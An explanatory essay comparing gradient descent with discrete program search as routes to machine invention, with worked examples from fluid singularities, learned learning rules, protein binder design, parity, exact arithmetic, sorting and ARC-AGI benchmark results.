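A neural network takes y as input and outputs U. The residual is the left side of the last equation, calculated from that output, and is zero everywhere for an exact solution. Suppose λ is 1/2 and, at y = 2, the network gives U = −0.9 with a slope of −0.25. The residual is 0.45 − 0.525 = −0.075, so this point adds 0.075², or about 0.0056, to the loss. With the same slope and the correct value, U = −1, the residual is zero.

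The loss adds up squared residuals at many points. It also penalises rapid changes in the residual, to prevent large errors between the points. A further term fixes the solution's value at a chosen place, because otherwise the network could reach zero loss by outputting zero everywhere. The loss includes no example of a correct solution for the network to copy.

Standard optimisers weren't precise enough, so Wang and colleagues used the Gauss-Newton method, a form of gradient descent that also takes account of how the parameters jointly affect the errors. This method requires too much computation for large networks, but theirs had at most tens of thousands of parameters. In about three hours on one graphics processor, it reduced the largest residual for one solution to about 10⁻⁸. They then trained a second network to correct the remaining error, which reduced the residual to about 10⁻¹³,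 close to the hardware's rounding limit. This precision matters because a computer-assisted proof can use a sufficiently accurate approximation to show that a true solution exists nearby.

| Equations | New solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos, a one-dimensional model | One unstable | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Flow through porous material | One stable, three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
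| Boussinesq, closely related to three-dimensional flow next to a wall | Three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The Boussinesq solutions were the first smooth, unstable singularities of this shrinking kind found in an incompressible fluid without an outside force. They were numerical solutions, not yet proofs, and the case without a wall came later, in the work of 2026. Later in 2025, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* improved the precision of the more unstable solutions.

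When gradient descent adjusted λ along with the network, it reliably found only the stable solutions. For unstable ones, Wang and colleagues used other numerical methods. In one, they trained the network at two fixed values of λ, measured the residual near the centre for each, and extrapolated linearly to the λ at which it would reach zero. If the residual were 0.02 at λ = 1.30 and 0.01 at 1.35, the next value to try would be 1.40. This method adjusts a continuous number and doesn't search through symbols.

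People supplied much of the structure. They built the solution's symmetry and its behaviour at great distances into the network. When early results showed that solutions vanished unexpectedly fast near the centre, they built that in too. They also noticed a pattern in the successive values for the Boussinesq equations:

λₙ ≈ 1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863)

Here n is the number of directions in which the solution is unstable. For n = 4, the formula gives a starting point near 1.148. Chollet could credit the discovery to the people who set up the problem well, as he does with AlphaGo, but the same argument would apply to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

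Neural networks may not be essential here. Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos used polynomials instead in *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026). Their method took 13 seconds to compute the solution that had taken three hours, and reached a residual below 10⁻¹². However, they took the value of λ from earlier work, so they did not have to do a difficult part of the discovery. The result reduces the credit due to neural networks, but it gives none to program search. The program does make some discrete choices, such as splitting a region where the polynomials fit badly, but a set of polynomials with adjustable values is still a parametric model, and Yang and colleagues fitted it with a damped version of Gauss-Newton.

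### Learning rules

Inventing a rule for training other systems is a more demanding test of gradient descent, because Chollet expects program search to find algorithms of this kind. Discrete search found an optimiser in AlphaEvolve's matrix work. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google had already tried to evolve whole learning algorithms from scratch in AutoML-Zero, which they presented in 2020.

Each AutoML-Zero candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from mistakes. The instructions were basic mathematical operations such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. Evolution began with empty programs. The computer repeatedly copied a good program, changed an instruction or two in the copy and removed the oldest program in the population. The task was to sort small images into two classes after training on labelled examples.

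The search found a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, then added refinements that people had also discovered, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the network's weights over time. The best program classified about 84% of new images correctly, compared with 82% for a two-layer network designed by people. It also did better on other sets of images, including photographs of house numbers (88% against 85%). Discrete search can therefore find gradient descent, although in this case it rediscovered a known method on small problems.

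DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used gradients to find a rule for reinforcement learning. It relies on a meta-gradient, which measures how a small change in the rule would affect a learner's performance after training with it.

A learning rule with one parameter, its step size s, illustrates the calculation. Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ and its reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. At θ = 0, the slope of the reward is 6. The rule moves θ by s times the slope, so s = 0.1 takes θ to 0.6, where the slope is 4.8. Increasing s would therefore raise the reward after the update at a rate of 4.8 × 6 = 28.8. A small meta-gradient step of 0.001 × 28.8 changes s from 0.1 to 0.1288, and the same update would now take θ from 0 to 0.77 instead of 0.6.

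DiscoRL replaces s with the parameters of a neural network that serves as an agent's learning rule. The network takes the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and computes what the outputs should have been. The agent also makes extra predictions that have no assigned meaning, so the rule can determine what they predict. Many agents learn in many games at once, and gradient descent adjusts the rule to increase the agents' rewards.

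The version trained on 57 Atari games beat the existing rules on those games, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans by tree search. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, it averaged 13.86 over the middle half of the results. It also outperformed existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to find the rule. A second version, trained on 103 environments, reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance in Sokoban.

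The two systems faced different tasks, so their scores don't show which method is better. AutoML-Zero's rule has the advantage of being a program that people can read, while DiscoRL's is a network that its developers had to study by observing its behavior. But DiscoRL's rule meets Koza's criteria, though it was found without searching through programs, because it was new, competed with the best human designs and transferred to much harder problems.

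People chose DiscoRL's training games and specified the general form of the rule, and the agents chose among discrete actions, but none of this supplied the rule itself. As with GT Sophy, Chollet could object to the huge amount of practice, but the system still invented the rule. Sutton's account fits more easily, because the agents tried actions and the rewards determined which changes to the rule were kept.

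### Protein binders

Discrete search is easier to defend for proteins. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block part of a virus. Each position in a protein holds one of 20 amino acids, so there are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences of length 80.

BindCraft uses AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, to work back from a desired shape to a sequence. At first, each position holds a blend, such as 60% leucine, 30% valine and 10% other amino acids. AlphaFold2 predicts how the blended protein would attach to the target. The loss depends on the network's confidence and the number of contacts between the two proteins. Gradient descent adjusts the blends to reduce this loss, then gradually pushes each position towards a single amino acid. Blending x\*x with x + x and rounding to one of them uses the same method.

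In the last steps of this stage, the computer tries individual mutations and keeps those that help. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, another network then redesigns the parts of the binder that don't touch the target, to make the protein easier to produce and dissolve. A version of AlphaFold2 that was not trained on protein complexes checks the result, and filters reject designs predicted with low confidence or too few contacts.

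*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that 10 to 100% of BindCraft's designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* gives success rates generally below 1% or 0.01% for earlier methods. Testing ten designs gives a 65% chance of finding at least one binder if the success rate is 10%, and a chance of less than 10% if it is 1%.

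The earlier methods relied on less accurate estimates of how proteins fold and bind, so much of the improvement may come from using AlphaFold2 as the evaluator, regardless of the optimiser. Discrete steps also contribute more to the design here than in the other cases, because the mutations and the redesign change the sequence itself, while the filters only choose among existing designs. BindCraft is strong evidence that gradients can produce most of a new and useful design. To show that they can produce all of it, researchers would have to remove the later discrete steps and test the resulting proteins in the laboratory.

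### Pictures as mosaics

Diffusion models, the last case, support the sceptics. What they learn in training is how to remove noise from pictures.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024) note in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that, for any finite set of training pictures, the best possible noise remover has an exact formula and can only reproduce those pictures. Real models produce new pictures, so they must depart from this ideal.

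Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two limits built into convolutional networks, which process a picture through small windows. The network calculates each pixel's value from the surrounding patch alone, and it treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. Under these limits, the best possible noise remover makes every patch look like one from the training data, but neighbouring patches can come from different pictures. If a picture had 16 patches and each could come from any of 1,000 training pictures, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations. Patches must match where they overlap, which rules out most combinations but still leaves many.

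The theory can predict which image a trained model will generate from a particular sample of noise. For small convolutional models, it accounted for about 90% or more of the variation between pixels in a typical image. It also explains why such models generate clothes with three sleeves or hands with too many fingers. They make each patch fit its neighbours without ensuring that the whole image is coherent.

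These pictures are new only as arrangements of familiar pieces, and the newness comes from limits on the information the network can use. That resembles Chollet's description of a network as a store of patterns. But he thinks inventors recombine too, so recombination can't be the whole objection to calling the pictures inventions. The more important difference from the other cases is that a diffusion model's loss rewards it for resembling its training pictures, whereas the detector, fluid and protein systems had to solve a problem without being given the answer.

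The diffusion process does involve a nearly discrete choice. The ideal noise remover starts with a weighted average of many patches, and one patch comes to dominate as the noise fades. But this happens without testing whether the finished picture is good. Kamb and Ganguli's account explained only about three-quarters of the variation for networks with attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of a picture, so those networks may do more than assemble local patches.

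## Whether gradient descent can learn exact rules

Gradient descent has found detectors, proteins and other designs, but these only had to work well enough. Exact rules tolerate less error, because even rare mistakes add up over many steps. Chollet argues that training has almost no ability to produce such rules, even when a network could represent them. A proof about one such rule, parity, partly supports him.

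### Parity

In the parity problem, a hidden rule adds up some of the n bits in an input and outputs whether the sum is odd or even. If the rule uses the first and third of three bits, 110 gives odd and 111 gives even. The learner sees random inputs with the right answers and has to work out which of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of bits the rule uses.

A nearly right guess at the rule is no more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose the rule uses 20 of 30 bits and the guess uses only 19 of them. The guess is wrong whenever the missing bit is 1, which is half the time.

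*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that the gradient carries almost no information about the subset either. With even as +1 and odd as −1, each possible rule is a function h(x) with values ±1. Let p(x) be the network's output, g(x) the slope of that output with respect to the parameters, and G² the average squared length of g(x) over all inputs.

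1. With the loss ½(p − h)², the gradient is the average of (p − h)·g over all inputs. The part containing p·g is the same whatever the rule, so only the average of h·g can point towards the right subset.
2. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. Geometrically, the 2ⁿ rules behave like perpendicular directions, each of length 1.
3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of g along all these directions add up to at most G². Shared among 2ⁿ rules, that makes an average of at most G²/2ⁿ.

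The variance of the gradient from one rule to another is therefore at most G²/2ⁿ, whatever the network's architecture. For n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule typically has a size of at most √(G²/2³⁰) = G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from m random examples gives an error of roughly G/√m, so a single step would need about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible inputs, before this part was as large as the error.

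Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network large enough to represent any parity rule. Accuracy fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the network stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train it. The difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of the bits determines the parity. A suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

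Gradient descent can struggle to learn an exact rule even when there are no false minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that one type of model, the tree tensor network, has no false minima of the relevant kind when it learns the parity of all n bits. But from a half-learned state, every downhill path starts out almost flat. A small step of size t lowers the loss by an amount at most proportional to t to the power n/2, which is 10⁻¹⁵ for 30 bits and a step of 0.1.

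### Ways past the barrier

Parity is easy for a method that looks at examples one by one. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for bits that count and 0 for the others. If the answer for 110 is odd, s₁ + s₂ is odd. If the answer for 111 is even, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even, so s₃ must be 1. If the answer for 011 is odd, s₂ + s₃ is odd, so s₂ is 0 and therefore s₁ is 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, and for 30 bits it needs a few dozen examples and a fraction of a second. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, individual examples contain constraints that averages can miss. But if some of the answers are wrong, the equations contradict each other and the problem becomes hard again.

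*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) uses this difference to prove that gradient training has no such limit in principle. A suitably built network can match any efficient learning method, including Gaussian elimination, if each step uses a single example, but not if each step averages over many examples and the gradients contain a little noise. However, people have to build the starting network so that the gradient steps carry out the other method's calculations. The proof refutes the blanket claim that gradient descent can't learn parity, but it gives little reason to expect success from the random starting parameters developers normally use. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starts would fail.

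Worked steps also help by breaking a large search into smaller ones. Suppose the answer is the parity of 8 out of 16 bits. A learner that sees only the final answers faces 12,870 possible subsets. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, split the task into seven steps, each of which finds the parity of two earlier values. The first step has only 120 possible pairs, few enough for the gradient to pick out the right one. With every intermediate answer in the training data, their simplified transformer learned the rule in one gradient update. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) likewise derives a much better guarantee for the parity of all the bits with worked steps than without them.

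Writing out the steps for a hidden subset requires knowing the subset, so a model trained on those steps is taught the rule rather than discovering it. But a few worked examples can be enough. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits, using a mixture of bare answers and answers with worked steps. When worked examples were scarce, ordinary training failed. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer let the transformers learn the task, probably because answers with worked steps are correct, and so rewarded, more often.

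Discrete methods meet the same barrier. In Leslie Valiant's mathematical model of evolution, mutation produces variants and selection keeps those that agree with the target more often. Valiant proved that parity rules can't evolve in this model, as *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) recounts. Vitaly Feldman then proved that the rules that can evolve in it are exactly those a learner could find using only the correlations between its guesses and the target, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains. Genetic programming that scores programs by their accuracy would have the same trouble, since a guess with 19 of the parity rule's 20 bits still scores only 50%.

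A program search does well if the rule is short and the search language contains XOR, the operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If the language also has a loop, it can express the parity of all the bits in a few symbols. If the rule is the parity of an unknown subset, the search still has to find that subset. At a million programs a second, trying every subset of 30 bits takes 18 minutes, and trying every subset of 60 bits takes more than 36,000 years. If only three of the 60 bits count, a search that tries smaller subsets first needs at most 36,051 tries. Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent can also learn such rules efficiently when the number of relevant bits stays fixed as the total number of bits grows.

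Parity is therefore poor evidence that discrete search is better than gradient descent. Representing each example as an equation and using the equations one at a time solves it.

### The same programs, different solvers

*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016), a study at Microsoft Research, compared both methods more fairly by giving them the same representation. It tested four solvers on 12 programming tasks, such as inverting the bits on a tape or adding two binary numbers, and gave each solver the same examples and the same space of programs.

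They blended the options at every choice in the program so that they could use gradient descent, as with x\*x and x + x in the first section. A gate in a circuit might start as 60% AND and 40% OR, and training would adjust the shares until one option dominated. The other three solvers used logic or linear programming to rule out many programs at a time. One of them, Sketch, fills the gaps in a partial program, searches for an input on which the result fails, adds that input to its examples and tries again.

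| Kind of program | Gradient descent | Linear programming | Z3 (logic solver) | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Boolean circuit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Blocks with jumps between them | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Assembly code | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The totals make gradient descent look better than it was, because it had up to 2,400 runs per task with different settings and starting points, while each of the other methods had one run of up to four hours. In one of its six successes, only one of the 2,400 runs worked.

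A simpler puzzle shows what went wrong. A ring of bits must be filled in so that the first bit is 0 and every neighbouring pair has an even sum. All the bits must then be 0, which a logic solver can deduce one bit at a time. Gradient descent instead adjusts the probability that each bit is 1. If a stretch of bits has reached 1 while the rest are at 0, a bit at the boundary sits at 0.5 because its two neighbours push it equally hard in opposite directions. The slope there is zero, so training stops. Without special tuning, gradient descent solved rings of 4 bits in every run, 8 bits in 53% of runs, 16 bits in 14% and 32 bits in none.

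Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more parts than the program needed. When Gaunt and colleagues used it to build a NAND gate from two simpler gates, 36% of runs succeeded. With a third gate available, 60% did. On the harder circuits, too, spare gates and wires gave gradient descent more ways to reach a solution, while a larger problem generally slowed the constraint solvers. This may partly explain why training works so well in neural networks, which have far more parameters than most rules need. The discrete solvers clearly did better on the programs in this comparison, which had few spare parts.

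### Adding numbers of any length

Addition has a short, exact procedure, and it is Chollet's main example of what neural networks can't learn. According to Deep Learning with Python, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never exact, because a fixed chain of continuous transformations is poorly suited to steps such as carrying. Chollet puts language models' accuracy on addition at 70% but doesn't give the length of the numbers, which greatly affects the result.

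*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, asking only for the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code. Most made errors at 20 digits. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results support Chollet's position for models that must answer without intermediate steps or tools.

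Transformers trained specifically for addition also have trouble with numbers longer than those in their training data. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer learned to add 20-digit numbers but scored 0% on 100-digit ones. Labels that mark which digits line up can help a lot. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists a 2024 result of 97.9% on 100-digit sums after training on 20 digits. That is impressive but inexact. If errors occur independently at each digit, the same network would get only about 35% of 5,000-digit sums right.

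Papailiopoulos runs a challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. OpenAI's coding agent Codex trained one with 1,644 parameters. There are about 10²⁰ such sums, so the network must have learned something much more compact than a table of memorised answers. But the challenge fixes the length of the numbers and allows some errors, so this result doesn't show that the network learned the exact rule for addition.

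Other designs do far better. *Rational Transductors* adds a component that tracks a state, such as a carry, from digit to digit. The modified network made no errors on sums of up to 1,000 digits after training on 20.

The best evidence so far comes from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), which trained a small network to do written arithmetic on a grid of symbols. At each step the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell, so it must keep anything else it needs, such as a carry, in its internal state. The training data record what an expert program read and what it did next, but not its internal state. Gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the expert's next action.

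For decimal addition, the network trained on 250 of these records, with numbers of at most three digits. The best versions passed every test up to 5,000 digits, the longest Papazov and colleagues tried. One test added two numbers made entirely of nines, which took 50,070,010 consecutive correct actions. Networks trained on multiplications of up to five digits could multiply 1,000-digit numbers. Two older kinds of recurrent network did equally well on binary arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on one design. The training schedule does matter, though, and many runs fell short.

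Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run other programs. It trained on 75 records of five simple programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. It then correctly ran those five programs, and five it had never seen, on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

No number of successful tests can establish that a learned rule is exact. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), a few training runs of the Neural GPU, a 2015 network, produced versions that could add random 2,000-digit binary numbers, but every version failed on some highly regular examples only a few digits long. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for one class of transformers, no learning algorithm can determine when it has enough data to be correct at every length.

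Papazov and colleagues therefore extracted discrete rules from their networks. In one method, they grouped similar internal states and recorded which symbol led from one group to another, producing a table of states and actions. GPT-6 Astra wrote eight proofs that such tables correctly add, multiply or run other programs on inputs of any length, and Papazov and colleagues verified the proofs. The guarantee extends to the networks themselves only if certain assumptions about their internal states hold. These assumptions have passed experimental checks but have not so far been proved.

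The training records didn't guarantee this outcome. Papazov and colleagues built false rules that match the expert on every number in the training range but stop too early on longer ones. For binary addition, a false rule needs 14 states, while the expert has 11. Even networks large enough to hold the false rules usually learned a rule that kept working on longer numbers. With their choice of design and starting point, gradient descent seems to have favoured the general rule, as a search that tries shorter rules first would.

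This refutes the claim that gradient training can't find an exact adding procedure. Chollet can point out that the network worked inside a discrete grid that people had programmed, and that the records demonstrated a procedure people already had. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method, including program search, can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, so needing some extra help isn't a weakness peculiar to gradient descent. But the use of demonstrations matters more for invention. DreamCoder built its sorting program without any demonstration of the steps, while Papazov and colleagues' networks had a demonstration of every action.

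*Sketchpad* (2026) studies written arithmetic in a small vision-language model. Adding one column involves only 242 different views, because the carry has two possible values and each of the two digits has eleven, counting a blank. A computer can check all 242, which is a practical way to make sure that a fitted network follows a discrete rule.

### Sorting longer lists

Chollet's other example was sorting, where he expects longer lists to require complete retraining. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers on lists of 16 numbers. All the networks sorted random lists of that length, but in two different ways.

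Some networks used only the first layer's attention to find the next number to write. It picked several candidates close in value, and later parts of the network chose among them. These networks failed on longer lists and on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in random order. Other networks used attention in both layers. The first layer dealt with numbers that were close together and gave the second a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrowed its choice. These networks sorted lists of every length they could receive, almost without error.

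The difference comes from the gaps between numbers. If the numbers run from 1 to 512, a random list of 16 has gaps of about 30 on average, while a list of all 512 has gaps of exactly 1. A method that handles small gaps poorly therefore looks perfect on short random lists but fails on long ones. The random starting parameters determined which method a network learned, and Gatmiry and colleagues could influence the outcome by changing the scale of those parameters in each layer.

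Chollet is therefore wrong that longer lists always require retraining, but right that training takes a lot of data. The networks trained on about 246 million lists, although they could sort 16 numbers correctly well before training ended. They can sort only numbers in their fixed vocabulary, a limit that an ordinary sorting program doesn't have. The two-layer method was also not better on every task, since networks that relied on one layer did better on longer lists when the task was to find the smallest number.

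### Predicting orbits without finding the law

In arithmetic, people know the rule beforehand and can check whether a network has learned it, but science often starts from observations alone. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, tested whether a transformer that predicted the paths of simulated planets very accurately had also learned Newtonian mechanics. The researchers gave the model a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. A model that relied on Newton's law should have extrapolated to the right forces, but this model's predictions implied a different law of gravity for each planetary system.

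They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits given numbers, to summarise the forces the model predicted. The resulting formula made no physical sense. Symbolic regression is a kind of program search, like the one that found x\*x in the first section, so here a discrete search showed what the fitted network had failed to learn.

A model can make good predictions from a wrong law. For example, if the true force at distance r is 1/r² and a planet's distance varies only between 0.95 and 1.05, the straight line 3 − 2r gives the force to within 1%. At r = 2, however, the true force is 0.25, while the line gives −1, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away. A formula search that required an exact fit would reject the line. With noisy measurements, it could accept the line too, and like curve fitting, it would need data from a wider range of distances.

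*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed despite having as many as 20 billion tokens of data. The title refers to the difference between Kepler's ellipses, which describe where a planet will go, and Newton's laws, which explain why. The paper attributes what a transformer learns about the world to its inductive biases, the ways its design and training favor some solutions over others. This fits the other evidence, since the network that added by rotation needed a penalty on large parameters before it found a general rule, and the sorting networks needed the right starting point. Vafa and colleagues found that one training method didn't favor the law, which doesn't rule out finding it by gradient descent.

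### Two ways to draw the same picture

Two networks can also give identical outputs and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, compared networks evolved by visitors to Picbreeder with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. Their internal representations were radically different. Kumar and colleagues call those of the trained networks "fractured", because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single idea, and "entangled", because ideas that should be independent affect each other.

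Two networks could draw the same face, identical in every pixel, but represent it differently. One might calculate each point's distance from the centre line and use it to draw both eyes, so that changing one parameter widens both. The other might draw each eye separately, with parameters that also affect the mouth. The first network would be much easier to adapt to draw a new face. If large models have fractured representations, they might perform well on familiar tasks and still be poor at the recombination that Chollet thinks inventors rely on.

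The comparison can't settle whether search is better than gradient descent, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it does. The images are a toy problem, and the result isn't direct evidence about language models. The evolved networks were also neural networks with continuous parameters, so discrete programs can't explain the difference. On Picbreeder, people chose which images to keep, the networks grew gradually, and nobody aimed for the final picture from the start, whereas gradient descent had a fixed target. To separate these possible causes, researchers could evolve networks towards a fixed image, or train a network by gradient descent on the same series of intermediate images that Picbreeder visitors chose.

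## Whether reasoning models search, and whether training takes them beyond their data

The adding and sorting networks each learned one rule in training and then applied it. A reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers, often has to solve problems whose rules it did not see in training. ARC-AGI tests how well a system handles such problems. Researchers have tried program search, neural networks and combinations of the two on it since 2019, so its results are directly relevant to Chollet's claim.

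### One puzzle

A puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes one that OpenAI's o3 failed in December 2024. The first grid contains single blue squares and some larger rectangles. To get the second grid, the solver draws a line between the blue squares. Any rectangle that the line crosses turns blue.

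Suppose a new grid has blue squares at both ends of row 4, a red rectangle covering part of rows 3 to 5, and another covering part of rows 7 and 8. In the correct answer, a blue line runs along row 4, the first rectangle is blue and the second is still red. A program could do this in five steps: find the single blue squares, pair them up, draw a line between each pair, find the rectangles, and recolour those that a line crosses. If each step is one of 30 primitives, the blind search from the first section would find the program within 24 seconds. If the language lacks those operations, the program is much longer and the search may never reach it.

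Case and Danger explain that no two puzzles share a rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance. Two to six examples are also too few to train a network in the usual way. All the rules use ideas nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness, and most people can solve most of the puzzles.

### Scores on three versions

Program search was well ahead of language models at first. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet recalls that basic brute-force enumeration had reached up to 50% on version 1 of ARC-AGI years earlier. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, base language models, those trained only to predict text, grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their score rose only to around 10%. This is Chollet's best evidence that making a fitted curve bigger doesn't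 make it able to adapt. However, Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o by running the programs it wrote, so the network contained a lot of relevant knowledge that its direct answers didn't show.

The o3 preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize has since used later prices to revise the costs given in the first section to $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. People solved the puzzles for about $5 each. The published token counts imply about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the extra cost came from more attempts, not longer ones. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and at the time ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the released version's medium setting scored about double the roughly 30%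 at which systems with a single chain of thought had levelled off.

Version 2, introduced in March 2025, dropped the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each puzzle. Base models fell back to 0%. Claude Opus 4 led ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best* with 8.6%, at $1.93 per puzzle. Specialised contest entries scored higher that year for less money. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that 1,455 teams took part and the top score was 24%. They call the year's theme the "refinement loop", in which a system keeps improving a program for one puzzle.

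Work on both sides of the dispute won prizes. The winning system, NVARC, was neural. ARC Prize gave first place among the papers to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network of only seven million parameters that repeatedly refines its answer without a discrete program. Second place went to a system in which a language model evolves programs.

AlexNot, the symbolic system described in the first section, came later. It solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles, close to the 12.6% that took third place in the 2025 contest, although the contest used hidden puzzles. The contest entries cost $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.0% on the private set, but the two scores may not cover the same puzzles, so the gain of 7.5 points is approximate. If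 AlexNot solved 13.33% of the hidden puzzles independently of NVARC, the two together would solve about 34%. The actual result is not far below that, so the symbolic system seems to have solved many puzzles that the neural one missed.

By the end of 2025, general-purpose reasoning models had scored higher on version 2 than any of these systems. Version 3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. R&D World reports that every leading model tested at launch scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identified a common failure, in which a model worked out the immediate effect of an action but misinterpreted the game as a whole. ARC Prize's official scores rose quickly after the launch.

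| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump on version 3 came from a change in the test, and the last column mixes results from two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, scored at most 62.7% in the standard set-up, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% even at the lowest setting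 for reasoning effort. Building on earlier reasoning therefore mattered much more than reasoning longer about each move. Chollet had objected that a network's parameters stay fixed after training. Astra's did too, but it adapted by using what it had stored from earlier in the game.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Blind trial and error would have taken far more actions, and ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The comparison leaves out the computing and training behind each action, which Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency would count. Still, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence earlier.

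### Is o3 a program search?

In a December 2024 analysis, Chollet argued that o3 could recombine its stored programs into a new one for the puzzle at hand, a step he thinks ordinary language models lack. He therefore didn't see o3 as a victory for curve fitting. On this reading, the new program is the chain of thought, a list of instructions in ordinary language that the model then carries out. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, with another model to evaluate them, but he made clear that this was speculation.

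OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, said that the o-series models were still "just" language models, with much more reinforcement learning. If so, o3 produces its text one token at a time, like any other language model.

The two descriptions are compatible, because text written one token at a time can contain a search. Given the four pairs of numbers from the first section, a model might write that x + x returns 2 for an input of 1, which doesn't match the pair, and then that x\*x returns 0, 1, 4 and 9, which fits. The failed attempt stays in the text, and every later token depends on that text, so the model is less likely to propose x + x again. Sutton's variation, evaluation and selective retention can all happen within one answer.

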